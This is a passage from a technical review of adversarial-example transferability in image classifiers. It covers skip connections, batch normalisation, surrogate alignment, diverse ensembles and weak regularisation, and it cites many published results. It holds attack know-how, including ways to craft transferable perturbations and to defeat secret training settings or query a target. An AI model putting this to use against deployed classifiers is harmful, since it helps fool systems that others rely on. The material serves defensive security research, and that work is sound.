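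Cazenavette and colleagues explain the benefit through sparse coding, which represents a signal as a combination of a few patterns from a dictionary. A layer with a ReLU approximately solves a problem of this kind, and the whole network can be written as one large dictionary with columns $b_i$. The solution is less sensitive to noise when the dictionary has low mutual coherence, the largest absolute cosine between any two columns:

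$$\mu = \max_{i\neq j}\frac{|b_i\cdot b_j|}{\|b_i\|\,\|b_j\|}$$

If two patterns are nearly identical, a small change to the image can switch the representation from one to the other. Skip connections lower the minimum coherence the architecture allows. Training may not reach that minimum, so the theory explains why residual networks could be more stable but does not guarantee that they will be.

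The paper also introduces deep pursuit, which repeatedly refines the activations of all layers together instead of computing each layer once. With skip connections, deep pursuit soon became more robust than an earlier method that refines one layer at a time. Without them, it needed more iterations, because information could move only one layer per iteration.

All these results rely on FGSM, a weak one-step attack that made Mądry and colleagues' FGSM-trained networks look far more robust than they were. The skip connections may therefore have made the networks harder to attack in one step without making them robust to stronger attacks.

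Benz, Zhang and Kweon (2020), in *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability*, also removed skip connections, but measured how steady the input gradient is near an image:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,\nu}\left[\frac{\nabla_x L(x,y)\cdot\nabla_x L(x+\nu,y)}{\|\nabla_x L(x,y)\|\,\|\nabla_x L(x+\nu,y)\|}\right]$$

Here $\nu$ is small random noise, and a value of 1 means the gradient keeps its direction. Removing the skip connections made little difference to a 20-layer ResNet. In a 56-layer ResNet, it made a large difference early in training but only a marginal one by the end. If this holds more widely, a steadier gradient probably doesn't explain why residual networks make good surrogates.

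### Residual networks under adversarial training

Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, start from the opposite premise to Bortsova and colleagues. They call it a "well-founded observation" that residual connections make networks more robust, citing Cazenavette and colleagues. Each of the two claims rests on a paper with a narrower result.

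Huang and colleagues adversarially trained more than 1,200 networks and attacked them directly at a budget of 8/255. Their main findings concern which residual design works best, not whether residual networks beat plain ones, but one comparison does test an added skip connection. Squeeze-and-excitation modules, which rescale a layer's channels, lowered robustness when inserted in the usual way but raised it when the researchers put an extra skip connection around each module. In a large network on CIFAR-10, adding the modified module raised accuracy under PGD from 59.5% to 60.5%. The researchers suggest that the extra connection stops the module from suppressing or amplifying channels too strongly.

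Among residual networks, block design and training method both noticeably affected accuracy under attack. A 28-layer wide ResNet kept 52.4% accuracy under PGD with standard adversarial training, 55.9% with TRADES and 57.7% with MART. Enlarging this design from 36.5 million to 267 million parameters raised accuracy under AutoAttack only from 51.7% to 52.8%, both with TRADES. A redesigned residual network with 19.2 million parameters reached 54.4%. A difference between one ResNet and one plain network could therefore easily come from these choices rather than from the skip connections.

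Depth is another possible confounder, since residual networks are usually deeper than plain ones. Cheng and Hu (2020), in *Architectural Resilience to Foreground-and-Background Adversarial Noise*, found that greater depth usually made convolutional networks more resilient to perturbations that don't depend on any particular network, with diminishing returns. Huang and colleagues found no substantial correlation between depth alone and robustness, but at a fixed amount of computation, deep, narrow networks were more robust than shallow, wide ones, until the networks became too narrow.

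### Batch normalisation as a confounder

ResNets normally use batch normalisation, whereas VGGs come both with and without it. Benz and colleagues trained both kinds of network with and without batch normalisation and attacked them directly with PGD. The table shows accuracy on clean images and under two attacks, one limiting the perturbation's L2 norm to 0.25 and the other limiting the change in each colour value to 1/255.

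| Dataset | Network | Batch normalisation | Clean | Length 0.25 | 1/255 per value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | VGG16 | No | 71.6% | 15.6% | 1.8% |
| ImageNet | VGG16 | Yes | 73.4% | 6.0% | 0.6% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | No | 71.6% | 28.0% | 2.2% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | Yes | 76.5% | 19.5% | 0.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG16 | No | 91.9% | 34.0% | 63.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG16 | Yes | 93.7% | 28.6% | 56.1% |
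| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | No | 92.2% | 29.2% | 49.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | Yes | 95.6% | 9.2% | 36.4% |

Batch normalisation raised clean accuracy and lowered robustness in every pair. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-50 with batch normalisation was 25 points less robust to the length-limited attack than a VGG16 without it. When neither network had it, the gap was only 5 points. Under the other attack, the gap without batch normalisation was still 14 points, so normalisation doesn't explain all of the difference.

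On ImageNet, the ResNet-50 was more robust than the VGG16 to the length-limited attack. Without batch normalisation, the two networks had almost the same clean accuracy, but under attack the ResNet's accuracy was 28.0% and the VGG's was 15.6%. The ranking therefore depends on the dataset, even when accuracy and normalisation match. The networks in these comparisons still differ in depth and many other architectural details.

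Benz and colleagues argue that batch normalisation lowers robustness by making networks rely more on brittle features. To test this, they built a dataset in which each image's robust features pointed to one class and its brittle features to another. With batch normalisation, the network first relied on the robust features, matching their labels about 80% of the time, then switched to the brittle ones. Without it, the network relied on robust features throughout. Other kinds of normalisation also lowered robustness in most cases, so replacing batch normalisation with one of them would not remove the confounder. When networks were trained only on adversarial images, batch normalisation made no difference to robust accuracy.

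### Residual networks as surrogates

The "decreased transferability" in Benz and colleagues' title refers to adversarial examples made on surrogates with batch normalisation. It doesn't mean that batch normalisation protects a target from transferred attacks. The table shows how often examples made with the basic iterative method on four ImageNet surrogates fooled other networks.

| Surrogate | Batch normalisation | ResNet-152 | DenseNet-121 | MobileNetV2 | Inception-v3 |
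|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | Yes | 32.3% | 49.5% | 58.8% | 20.1% |
| VGG19 | No | 48.1% | 65.7% | 77.6% | 32.1% |
| ResNet-50 | Yes | 86.2% | 80.1% | 73.4% | 34.2% |
| ResNet-50 | No | 95.5% | 94.3% | 94.4% | 72.1% |

ResNet-50 was a much better surrogate than VGG19, even against Inception-v3, which has no skip connections. Without batch normalisation, attacks from ResNet-50 succeeded against Inception-v3 72.1% of the time, compared with 32.1% for attacks from VGG19. Accuracy doesn't explain this gap, because this version of VGG19 was slightly more accurate on clean images (72.4%, compared with 71.6%).

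On CIFAR-10, however, residual surrogates had no such advantage. Averaged over five targets (AlexNet, ResNet-50, a DenseNet, a ResNeXt and a wide ResNet), attacks succeeded 72.8% of the time from a VGG16 with batch normalisation and 71.0% from a ResNet-18. Without normalisation, the averages were 87.0% for the VGG16 and 87.6% for the ResNet-18. Four of the five targets had residual or dense connections, so attacks from the ResNet-18 should have succeeded more often if sharing such connections improved transfer.

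Removing batch normalisation from the surrogate improved transfer in every cell of the ImageNet table, although the targets were probably standard versions, most of which use batch normalisation. Removing it seems to make the surrogate a better source of attacks, by enough to outweigh any loss from the surrogate and target no longer matching. Measuring the effect of matching would also require targets without batch normalisation.

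*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (Su and colleagues, 2018) compared 18 ImageNet classifiers and found that differences in architecture affected transfer more than differences in size, although deeper networks within a family were slightly more robust. According to Bortsova and colleagues, these findings suggest that adversarial examples transfer only within a family, such as the VGGs or DenseNets. That has not held up as a general rule, since in Benz and colleagues' experiments, adversarial examples made on the standard ResNet-50 fooled a VGG19 71.6% of the time and MobileNetV2 73.4%.

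Newer architectures also show that skip connections do not guarantee a good surrogate. In Li and colleagues' comparison of ten networks, three with skip connections (EfficientNetV2-M, Swin-B and MLP-Mixer-B) were worse surrogates under the basic attack than VGG-19 and Inception-v3, which have none.

### Transfer attacks on residual targets

Whether residual targets are fooled more often depends on which networks are compared. In Zhang and colleagues' baseline on CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 surrogates fooled Inception-v3 as often as they fooled ResNet-50. In Benz and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, a standard ResNet-18 surrogate fooled three residual targets between 80.7% and 85.7% of the time, VGG16 73.3% of the time, and AlexNet, an older plain network, 24.7% of the time. The two plain targets differed by about 49 percentage points, far more than VGG16 differed from the residual targets.

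These results also allow a rough estimate of the matching effect of using residual networks for both surrogate and target. Taking ResNet-18 and VGG16 as the surrogates, with the three residual networks and AlexNet as the targets, the formula given earlier for the learning rate yields

$$83.4 + 28.7 - 84.6 - 24.7 = 2.8 \text{ points}$$

The first and third figures are average success rates against the residual targets, for attacks from ResNet-18 and VGG16 respectively. The second and fourth are success rates against AlexNet, for attacks from VGG16 and ResNet-18 respectively. An effect this small is weak evidence that skip connections promote similarity, but AlexNet is the only plain target used, and the effect could differ greatly with another.

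Results on medical images give no consistent ranking either. Bortsova and colleagues compared Inception-v3 with DenseNet-121, which has dense rather than residual connections between layers, and concluded that neither was clearly more robust to transferred attacks. On chest X-rays, Inception-v3 was more vulnerable on average, but the pre-trained versions differed little. On lymph node images, DenseNet-121 was slightly more vulnerable in most cases. On retina images, DenseNet-121 was slightly more vulnerable to attacks from Inception-v3 than Inception-v3 was to attacks from DenseNet-121, whereas Su and colleagues had found DenseNet-121 the more robust of the two on ImageNet.

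A direct test could use Cazenavette and colleagues' paired design at a moderate depth, where the chain networks still train well. Both versions would need the same normalisation and training, and similar clean accuracy. Running PGD attacks with each version as surrogate and each as target, as in the test proposed for the learning rate, would then separate the effects of the surrogate, the target and whether the two match.

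### A similarity score based on transfer

Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, took transfer itself as the measure of similarity. For networks $A$ and $B$, let $X_{AB}$ be the images that both classify correctly, and let $x_A$ and $x_B$ be the adversarial versions of an image $x$ made on each network. Their score, called similarity by attack transferability (SAT), is

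$$\mathrm{SAT}(A,B)=\log\max\left\{\varepsilon_s,\; \frac{100}{2|X_{AB}|}\sum_{x\in X_{AB}}\Big(\mathbb{1}[A(x_B)\neq y]+\mathbb{1}[B(x_A)\neq y]\Big)\right\}$$

where $\varepsilon_s$ is a small constant that prevents taking the logarithm of zero. The score is the logarithm of the transfer success rate, in per cent, averaged over both directions. If examples from $A$ fool $B$ 30% of the time and examples from $B$ fool $A$ 10% of the time, the average is 20% and the score is about 3.0. The maximum is about 4.6, the natural logarithm of 100.

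This score is useful for grouping networks, but it cannot show that similarity causes transfer, because it defines similarity as transfer. Averaging the two directions also hides whether a network is a good surrogate or an easy target. A pair with rates of 20% in both directions would get the same score of 3.0. Networks that resist all attacks would appear dissimilar even if they had learned the same features.

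Hwang and colleagues applied the score to 69 ImageNet classifiers with accuracies between 79% and 83%, using 50-step PGD at 8/255 on 5,000 images. The narrow range removes accuracy as a confounder. On a sample of eight networks, scores from PGD and AutoAttack had a correlation of 0.98, so the choice of attack mattered little.

The researchers sorted the networks into ten clusters. One contained most of the classic residual designs, including ResNet-50, ResNet-101, ResNeXt-50 and Wide ResNet-50. But networks with "ResNet" in their name appeared in six of the ten clusters. ResNet-101 and a variant called ResNet-101-C fell into different clusters, although they differed in only one of the 13 architectural components the researchers recorded. ResNet-101 begins with one 7 by 7 convolution, while the variant begins with three 3 by 3 convolutions. The variant also came from a different software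 library, so its training may have differed too.

The researchers trained a regression model to predict each pair's similarity score from the components on which the two networks differed. To find out which components are associated with similarity, they shuffled one component at a time and measured how much the predictions changed. The basic type of network (such as convolutional network or transformer) mattered most. The design of the first layers and the input resolution mattered about as much as normalisation, activation functions and attention. Depthwise convolution, a form of convolution that needs less computation, had little effect.

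Skip connections were not among the 13 components ranked. Almost all of the 69 networks have them in some form, so comparing these networks could reveal little about their effect. But sharing skip connections is not enough to make networks very similar, since the average score over all pairs was only 2.73, equivalent to a transfer success rate of about 15%.

Hwang and colleagues also compared networks with the same architecture but different training. The percentages in brackets are the average scores converted back into approximate success rates.

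| What differs between the networks | ResNet-50 | ViT-S |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights | 4.23 (69%) | 4.21 (67%) |
| Optimiser settings, such as learning rate and weight decay | 4.05 (57%) | 4.22 (68%) |
| Training regime, such as augmentation or type of supervision | 3.27 (26%) | 3.44 (31%) |

Varying the optimiser settings made little difference to the transformer and a modest difference to ResNet-50. The ResNet-50 runs covered learning rates and weight decays from a tenth to five times the default, a wider range than the transformer runs. Changing the training regime made a much larger difference to both.

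The researchers conclude that architecture contributes more to diversity than training does, because the average across architectures was even lower. But the 69 networks also differed in their starting weights, optimiser settings and, to some extent, training regimes, so part of the apparent effect of architecture could come from training, especially if transformers and convolutional networks tend to use different augmentation. The low scores between training regimes may not reflect a mismatch either, because the ResNet-50 group included networks trained with mixup and CutMix, which make poor surrogates even against targets trained the same way.

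### When the surrogate shares the target's family

Residual networks could also fall more often in practice simply because attackers use them so much. Suppose attacks succeed 70% of the time when surrogate and target are both residual or both plain, and 40% of the time otherwise. If 80% of attackers use a residual surrogate, the average success rates are

- 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 40% = 64% against a residual target;
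- 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 70% = 46% against a plain target.

Attacks fool the residual target 18 percentage points more often, although neither design is inherently weaker. The gap arises because attackers use residual surrogates more often. If they used both kinds equally often, attacks would fool each target 55% of the time. Published comparisons can have the same bias, because many use ResNet-50 as the surrogate.

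A developer might therefore gain some protection from an unusual architecture, as Bortsova and colleagues suggest, but only until attackers copy it or find a surrogate whose attacks transfer across architecture families. In Benz and colleagues' ImageNet results, attacks made on the standard ResNet-50 fooled ResNet-152 more often than they fooled MobileNetV2, by 13 percentage points. Removing batch normalisation from the surrogate reduced this gap to 1 point, with both success rates above 94%.

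## Experiments that change similarity directly

The experiments described so far changed a training or design choice, which usually alters several properties of a network besides its similarity to others. A more direct approach is to train networks to be more or less alike and measure how transfer changes. Researchers have fine-tuned surrogates to agree with other networks and trained ensembles (groups of networks that predict together) whose members differ. These experiments come closer to isolating the effect of similarity, but smoothness usually changes too.

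### Training a surrogate to agree with another network

Ma, Farahmand and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Model Alignment*, start with a trained surrogate and one or more independently trained networks, which they call witnesses. They fine-tune the surrogate to minimise

$$\frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{w\in\Omega} d\big(p_F(x),\,p_w(x)\big)$$

where $\Omega$ is the set of witnesses, and $p_F(x)$ and $p_w(x)$ are the class probabilities from the surrogate and a witness. In the main experiments, $d$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge. The correct label does not appear in the loss. Fine-tuning lasts for one pass through the original training images, because longer training could overfit the surrogate to the witness.

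The table shows transfer success rates for two surrogates, averaged over three runs of PGD at 4/255 on 1,000 ImageNet images. ViT-T is a small vision transformer and ViT-B is a larger one.

| Surrogate | Witness | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | Inception-v3 | ViT-T | ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | None | 61.5% | 50.6% | 36.1% | 25.6% | 18.9% |
| ResNet-50 | Another ResNet-50 | 71.4% | 59.6% | 40.8% | 26.3% | 19.3% |
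| ResNet-50 | ResNet-18 | 88.1% | 78.5% | 55.2% | 31.1% | 20.5% |
| ResNet-50 | ViT-B | 42.1% | 37.8% | 27.6% | 22.3% | 17.7% |
| ViT-B | None | 19.7% | 22.0% | 21.5% | 36.4% | 51.3% |
| ViT-B | Another ViT-B | 21.7% | 24.8% | 26.1% | 60.5% | 73.2% |
| ViT-B | DenseNet-121 | 33.6% | 39.6% | 38.5% | 83.8% | 82.5% |

Aligning the ResNet-50 with a ResNet-18 witness improved its attacks by 19 to 28 points against the three convolutional targets. Smaller witnesses generally worked better than larger ones, which Ma and colleagues attribute to small networks having less capacity for features that other networks don't share. Using four ResNet-18 witnesses instead of one gave little further improvement. Alignment also improved attacks that use momentum or random changes to the image. Attacks on the aligned ResNet-50 alone transferred better than attacks on the original ResNet-50 and ResNet-18 together.

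These gains fit the earlier argument that attacks should transfer better when the surrogate learns from a teacher's labels than from uniformly smoothed ones.

### Similarity or smoothness?

Ma and colleagues found that aligning the surrogate ResNet-50 with a ResNet-18 raised the gradient similarity between the two from 0.043 to 0.096. It also reduced the largest eigenvalue of the surrogate's input Hessian on clean images from 4.16 to 1.25, and the length of its input gradient from 0.056 to 0.032. After alignment, more of the perturbations' strength was in broad, low-frequency patterns, which earlier work associates with features that people can recognise.

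Either the higher similarity or the greater smoothness could explain the better transfer. The similarity figures also compare the surrogate with its witness, so they don't show whether the surrogate's gradients moved closer to those of a VGG or an Inception network.

Results with different witnesses suggest that alignment is mostly a surrogate effect, making the surrogate better or worse against targets in general. If transfer depended on resembling the target, a transformer witness should give the best attacks on transformers. However, a ViT-B surrogate fooled ViT-B targets 82.5% of the time after alignment with a DenseNet, compared with 73.2% after alignment with another ViT-B. Aligning a ResNet-50 with a ViT-B even slightly weakened its attacks on ViT-B targets.

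Ma and colleagues suggest that transformers and convolutional networks learn different features, and that a transformer can adapt to a convolutional network more easily than the reverse. Another possibility is that the surrogate picks up the effects of its witness's training. Ma and colleagues trained the transformers with mixup, CutMix and label smoothing, but the convolutional networks with only cropping, resizing and flipping. The first three methods all made convolutional surrogates worse in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. Convolutional witnesses may therefore help a transformer surrogate by reversing some of the harm from its own training. Using transformer witnesses trained without mixing or smoothing would test this.

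Smoothness is unlikely to be the whole explanation either. Ma and colleagues argue that soft labels make the loss surface smoother. If that holds for labels from any witness, transformer witnesses should have improved the ResNet-50 too. To separate the two factors, an experimenter could train one copy of the surrogate with a Jacobian penalty until it is as smooth as an aligned copy, then compare how well attacks from the two copies transfer.

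Ma and colleagues tried four ways of matching internal activations, each aligning the ResNet-50's last hidden layer with a ResNet-18's, and the gains against DenseNet-121 ranged from 3 to 29 points. How much transfer improves when two networks' representations are made more alike evidently depends on what has to match, which may be one reason a single CKA score predicts transfer so poorly.

### Training the members of an ensemble to differ

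Lower similarity should make it harder for one perturbation to fool every member of an ensemble. Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *TRS* (transferability reduced smooth ensemble), train $N$ members together with a loss of the form

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L_i \;+\; \frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\Big[\lambda_a\,L_{\text{sim}}(i,j)+\lambda_b\,L_{\text{smooth}}(i,j)\Big]$$

Each part has a separate purpose:

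- $L_i$ is member $i$'s ordinary classification loss, which keeps it accurate.
- $L_{\text{sim}}$ penalises similarity between two members' input gradients, pushing them towards a right angle.
- $L_{\text{smooth}}$ penalises a pair of members for lacking smoothness.
- $\lambda_a$ and $\lambda_b$ set the strengths of the two penalties.

The smoothness term is necessary because curvature can raise the target's loss even when the two gradients are at right angles and the first-order rise is zero.

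Decision boundaries have the same problem. Two boundaries could be staircases that climb the same diagonal, with one running horizontally wherever the other runs vertically. They would be at right angles almost everywhere, yet small enough steps would bring them arbitrarily close together. A perturbation that clearly crosses one would also cross the other. Smooth networks cannot have such sharp corners, so right angles between their gradients give more information about the boundaries further out.

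This is compatible with the finding that smooth surrogates are better for crafting attacks. Smoothness extends the relation between the models' gradients at the clean image to nearby inputs, so it helps an attack transfer when those gradients are similar and hinders it when they are at right angles.

Yang and colleagues compared their method with six other ways of training ensembles, using eight white-box attacks and images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They report that their method produced much more robust ensembles than the others, that it reduced transfer between members, and that both penalties contributed.

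White-box attacks on an ensemble don't only test transfer between its members, because the attacker can use all their gradients at once. If three members have gradients of equal length at right angles to each other, a step along their sum has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{3}$, or 0.58, with each gradient. Each member's loss then rises 58% as much as it would under an attack on that member alone. Dissimilar gradients therefore weaken such an attack but don't stop it. Some of the robustness probably comes from the smoothness penalty, which would help even a single network.

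DVERGE, a 2020 method that Yang and colleagues used as one of their baselines, works on features instead of gradients. It uses a form of adversarial training to make the ensemble's members rely on different brittle features, so that a perturbation exploiting one member's features should not fool the others. The TRS ensemble was more robust than DVERGE in this comparison, though Yang and colleagues were testing their own method.

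### Varying the settings within an ensemble

A simpler way to create differences is to train each ensemble member separately. Andreina, Zimmer and Karame (2024), in *On the Robustness of Distributed Machine Learning against Transfer Attacks*, gave each member its own share of the training data and tuned its learning rate, momentum and weight decay on that share. In some ensembles they also chose the architecture, optimiser or learning-rate schedule at random for each member. They averaged the members' probabilities to get the ensemble's prediction.

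They attacked the ensembles at a budget of 8/255 with three related methods that use several surrogates at once. The table gives average robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and clean accuracy for the largest ensembles.

| Ensemble | 3 members | 5 members | 7 members | Clean accuracy, 7 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, all the data for each member | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.94 |
| Separate data, separate tuning | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
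| Also varied architecture | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Also varied optimiser | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Also varied schedule | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Also varied all three | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.82 |

In a regression on these results, separate tuning raised robust accuracy by 34.5 points, and each extra member added 2.9 points. Varying the architecture, optimiser or schedule changed it by less than one point, and none of these effects was statistically significant. Andreina and colleagues conclude that diverse hyperparameters matter and that the other three choices have little impact.

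The second conclusion applies only to whether an ensemble benefits from mixing architectures or optimisers when its members already have separate data and tuning. The experiment did not test whether attacks transfer better when the surrogate and target share an architecture or optimiser.

The 34.5-point gain also reflects several changes at once. Each member of the standard ensembles was trained on all the data with publicly available code, while each tuned member was trained on only a third, a fifth or a seventh of the data. The gain could come from separate data, from different settings, or from settings that would make any single network harder to attack. On FashionMNIST, a collection of small clothing images, tuning had no significant effect, but the standard ensembles already had a robust accuracy of about 0.94, which left little room for improvement.

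### Separate data or weak regularisation?

Zimmer and Karame provide a cleaner test of separate data, because they used the same settings for every member of an ensemble. At the default settings, when every member was trained on the full CIFAR-10 training set, robust accuracy against transferred attacks was 0.00 for ensembles of three, five and seven. When the members were trained on separate data, it was 0.07 for ensembles of three, 0.45 for five and 0.63 for seven. With separate data, the clean accuracy of the ensembles of seven fell from 0.96 to 0.86.

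Separate data looks like a strong protection here, but dividing the data also reduces the number of training steps. With a seventh of the images, each member takes a seventh as many steps per epoch, so weight decay has far less time to act. Zimmer and Karame's other experiments make it possible to restore some of that decay without changing how they divided the data. For the ensemble of seven, each of the following changes quadruples the total decay, by the rough calculation used earlier for single networks:

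- raising the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.4 reduced robust accuracy to 0.17;
- raising weight decay from 5×10⁻⁴ to 2×10⁻³ reduced it to 0.14;
- cutting the batch size from 128 to 32 reduced it to 0.11.

Clean accuracy rose to 0.89 or 0.90 in all three cases, so images the ensembles already misclassified could account for most of these scores. The protection had almost disappeared, even though the members still learned from separate data. Weak regularisation seems to explain most of the original gain.

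The members of the ensembles that Andreina and colleagues tuned may also have resisted attacks because they were weakly regularised, whether or not they differed from one another. Three of the five base configurations used forms of SGD. Tuning gave those three learning rates between 0.006 and 0.033 and weight decays of 10⁻⁴ or less, all well below the defaults that Zimmer and Karame used.

Across ensembles of three, five and seven members with all three choices varied, average gradient similarity to the surrogates was 0.028, 0.029 and 0.020, while robust accuracy was 0.66, 0.67 and 0.73. Three points are too few to establish a relationship between the two, and Andreina and colleagues found no clear trend in similarity when they varied architecture, optimiser or schedule.

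### The cost against attackers who query the target

Settings that make transfer harder can help an attacker who queries the target. Zimmer and Karame tested this with SquareAttack, which changes square patches of the image at random and uses the target's output scores to decide which changes to keep. They allowed 500 queries per image and a perturbation budget of 8/255.

| Target | Learning rate | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, transfer | Robust accuracy, queries |
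|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.26 |
| One network, CIFAR-10 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| Seven networks, full data | 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| Seven networks, full data | 10⁻⁴ | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| Seven networks, separate data | 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.41 |
| Seven networks, separate data | 10⁻⁴ | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.20 |
| One network, ImageNet | 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.11 | 0.34 |
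| One network, ImageNet | 10⁻³ | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.12 |

Lowering the learning rate halved a single network's robustness to query attacks on CIFAR-10 and cut it by about two-thirds on ImageNet. With separate data, it even slightly reduced robustness to transfer attacks, so the ensemble of seven networks did worse on all three measures.

Zimmer and Karame explain the cost with a bound from earlier work. If the loss must rise by $c$ to change the prediction, and the target's input gradient has length $\|g\|$, the perturbation needs a length of at least

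$$\|\delta\| \;\ge\; \frac{c}{\|g\|} - \frac{2\sigma c^2}{\|g\|^3}$$

where $\sigma$ is the largest eigenvalue of the target's input Hessian. With $c=1$ and $\|g\|=2$, the minimum is 0.5 when $\sigma=0$ and 0.25 when $\sigma=1$. A less smooth target may therefore fall to a smaller perturbation. The attacker doesn't need a surrogate to find it, so a mismatch in training offers no protection.

How much robustness to queries is lost depends on which setting the developer changes. In single networks, robustness to queries was 0.23 to 0.28 when weight decay was reduced to between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵, compared with 0.28 at the default. Repeated measurements of the default network ranged from 0.26 to 0.34, so weak decay did little measurable harm. In ensembles of three networks with separate training data, however, a decay of 10⁻⁶ lowered robustness to queries from 0.46 to 0.35.

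Zimmer and Karame searched 100 combinations of settings for each kind of target, looking for high clean accuracy and robustness to both attacks. The next table compares the best results with those of an adversarially trained network. The figures for adversarial training are their own results plus the differences they report.

| Target | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, transfer | Robust accuracy, queries |
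|---|---|---|---|
| One tuned network | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Seven tuned networks, full data | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Five tuned networks, separate data | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| Three tuned networks, separate data with uneven classes | 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Adversarially trained network | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.68 |

Adversarial training did better against both attacks, with almost the same clean accuracy as the single tuned network. Its main disadvantage is that it takes up to 40 GPU-hours per network. The tuned network trained for only 41 epochs, not counting the search. The tuned results are probably optimistic, because the search selected settings by their scores against these attacks.

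The chosen learning rates range from 0.0017 to 0.14, and the weight decay values from 2.6×10⁻⁶ to 0.005. But by the same rough calculation as before, all four combinations apply less than a tenth of the default's total decay. This is further evidence that weak regularisation matters more than any one unusual setting.

### Should developers avoid standard components?

Bortsova and colleagues advised developers to rely less on standard components and to disclose less about their systems. Zimmer and Karame's results support this advice against one kind of attacker, who trains surrogates with default settings and cannot query the target. An unusual choice might stop about half of such attacks on a CIFAR-10 network, but it would also lower clean accuracy by 8 to 12 points. On ImageNet the benefit was much smaller.

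An attacker who copied the target's unusual settings might do much better. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments with adversarial training, attacks did far more damage when the attacker copied the target's training, but nobody seems to have tested this on weakly regularised targets.

Keeping the training settings secret helps only if the attacker has to guess them. Suppose attacks succeed 90% of the time when the surrogate shares the target's settings and 40% otherwise. If the developer secretly picks one of ten settings at random, an attacker who guesses once succeeds 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 40% = 45% of the time. But an attacker can train a surrogate with each setting and attack all ten together without knowing the developer's choice, although this takes more computation.

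An attacker may not need to train the surrogate in the same way as the target. Zhang and colleagues trained surrogates with SAM and a Jacobian penalty, and attacks from these surrogates transferred better to mixup and label-smoothed targets than attacks from matched surrogates did. The same surrogates might also work against targets trained with a low learning rate or weak decay.

Secrecy about the target protects it even less when an attacker can query it. Ma and colleagues used independently trained witnesses, but an attacker who can see the target's class probabilities could use the target itself as the witness and train a surrogate to agree with it. This would take many queries, and the resulting attacks might not transfer as well, but the attacker would not need to know the target's architecture or settings.

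Avoiding standard components is therefore reasonable as an easy extra obstacle to attackers, if the unusual choice barely reduces accuracy and doesn't make query-based attacks more effective. A developer should not rely on the resulting robustness without testing it against surrogates that share the choice, such as the same network trained from a different random seed.
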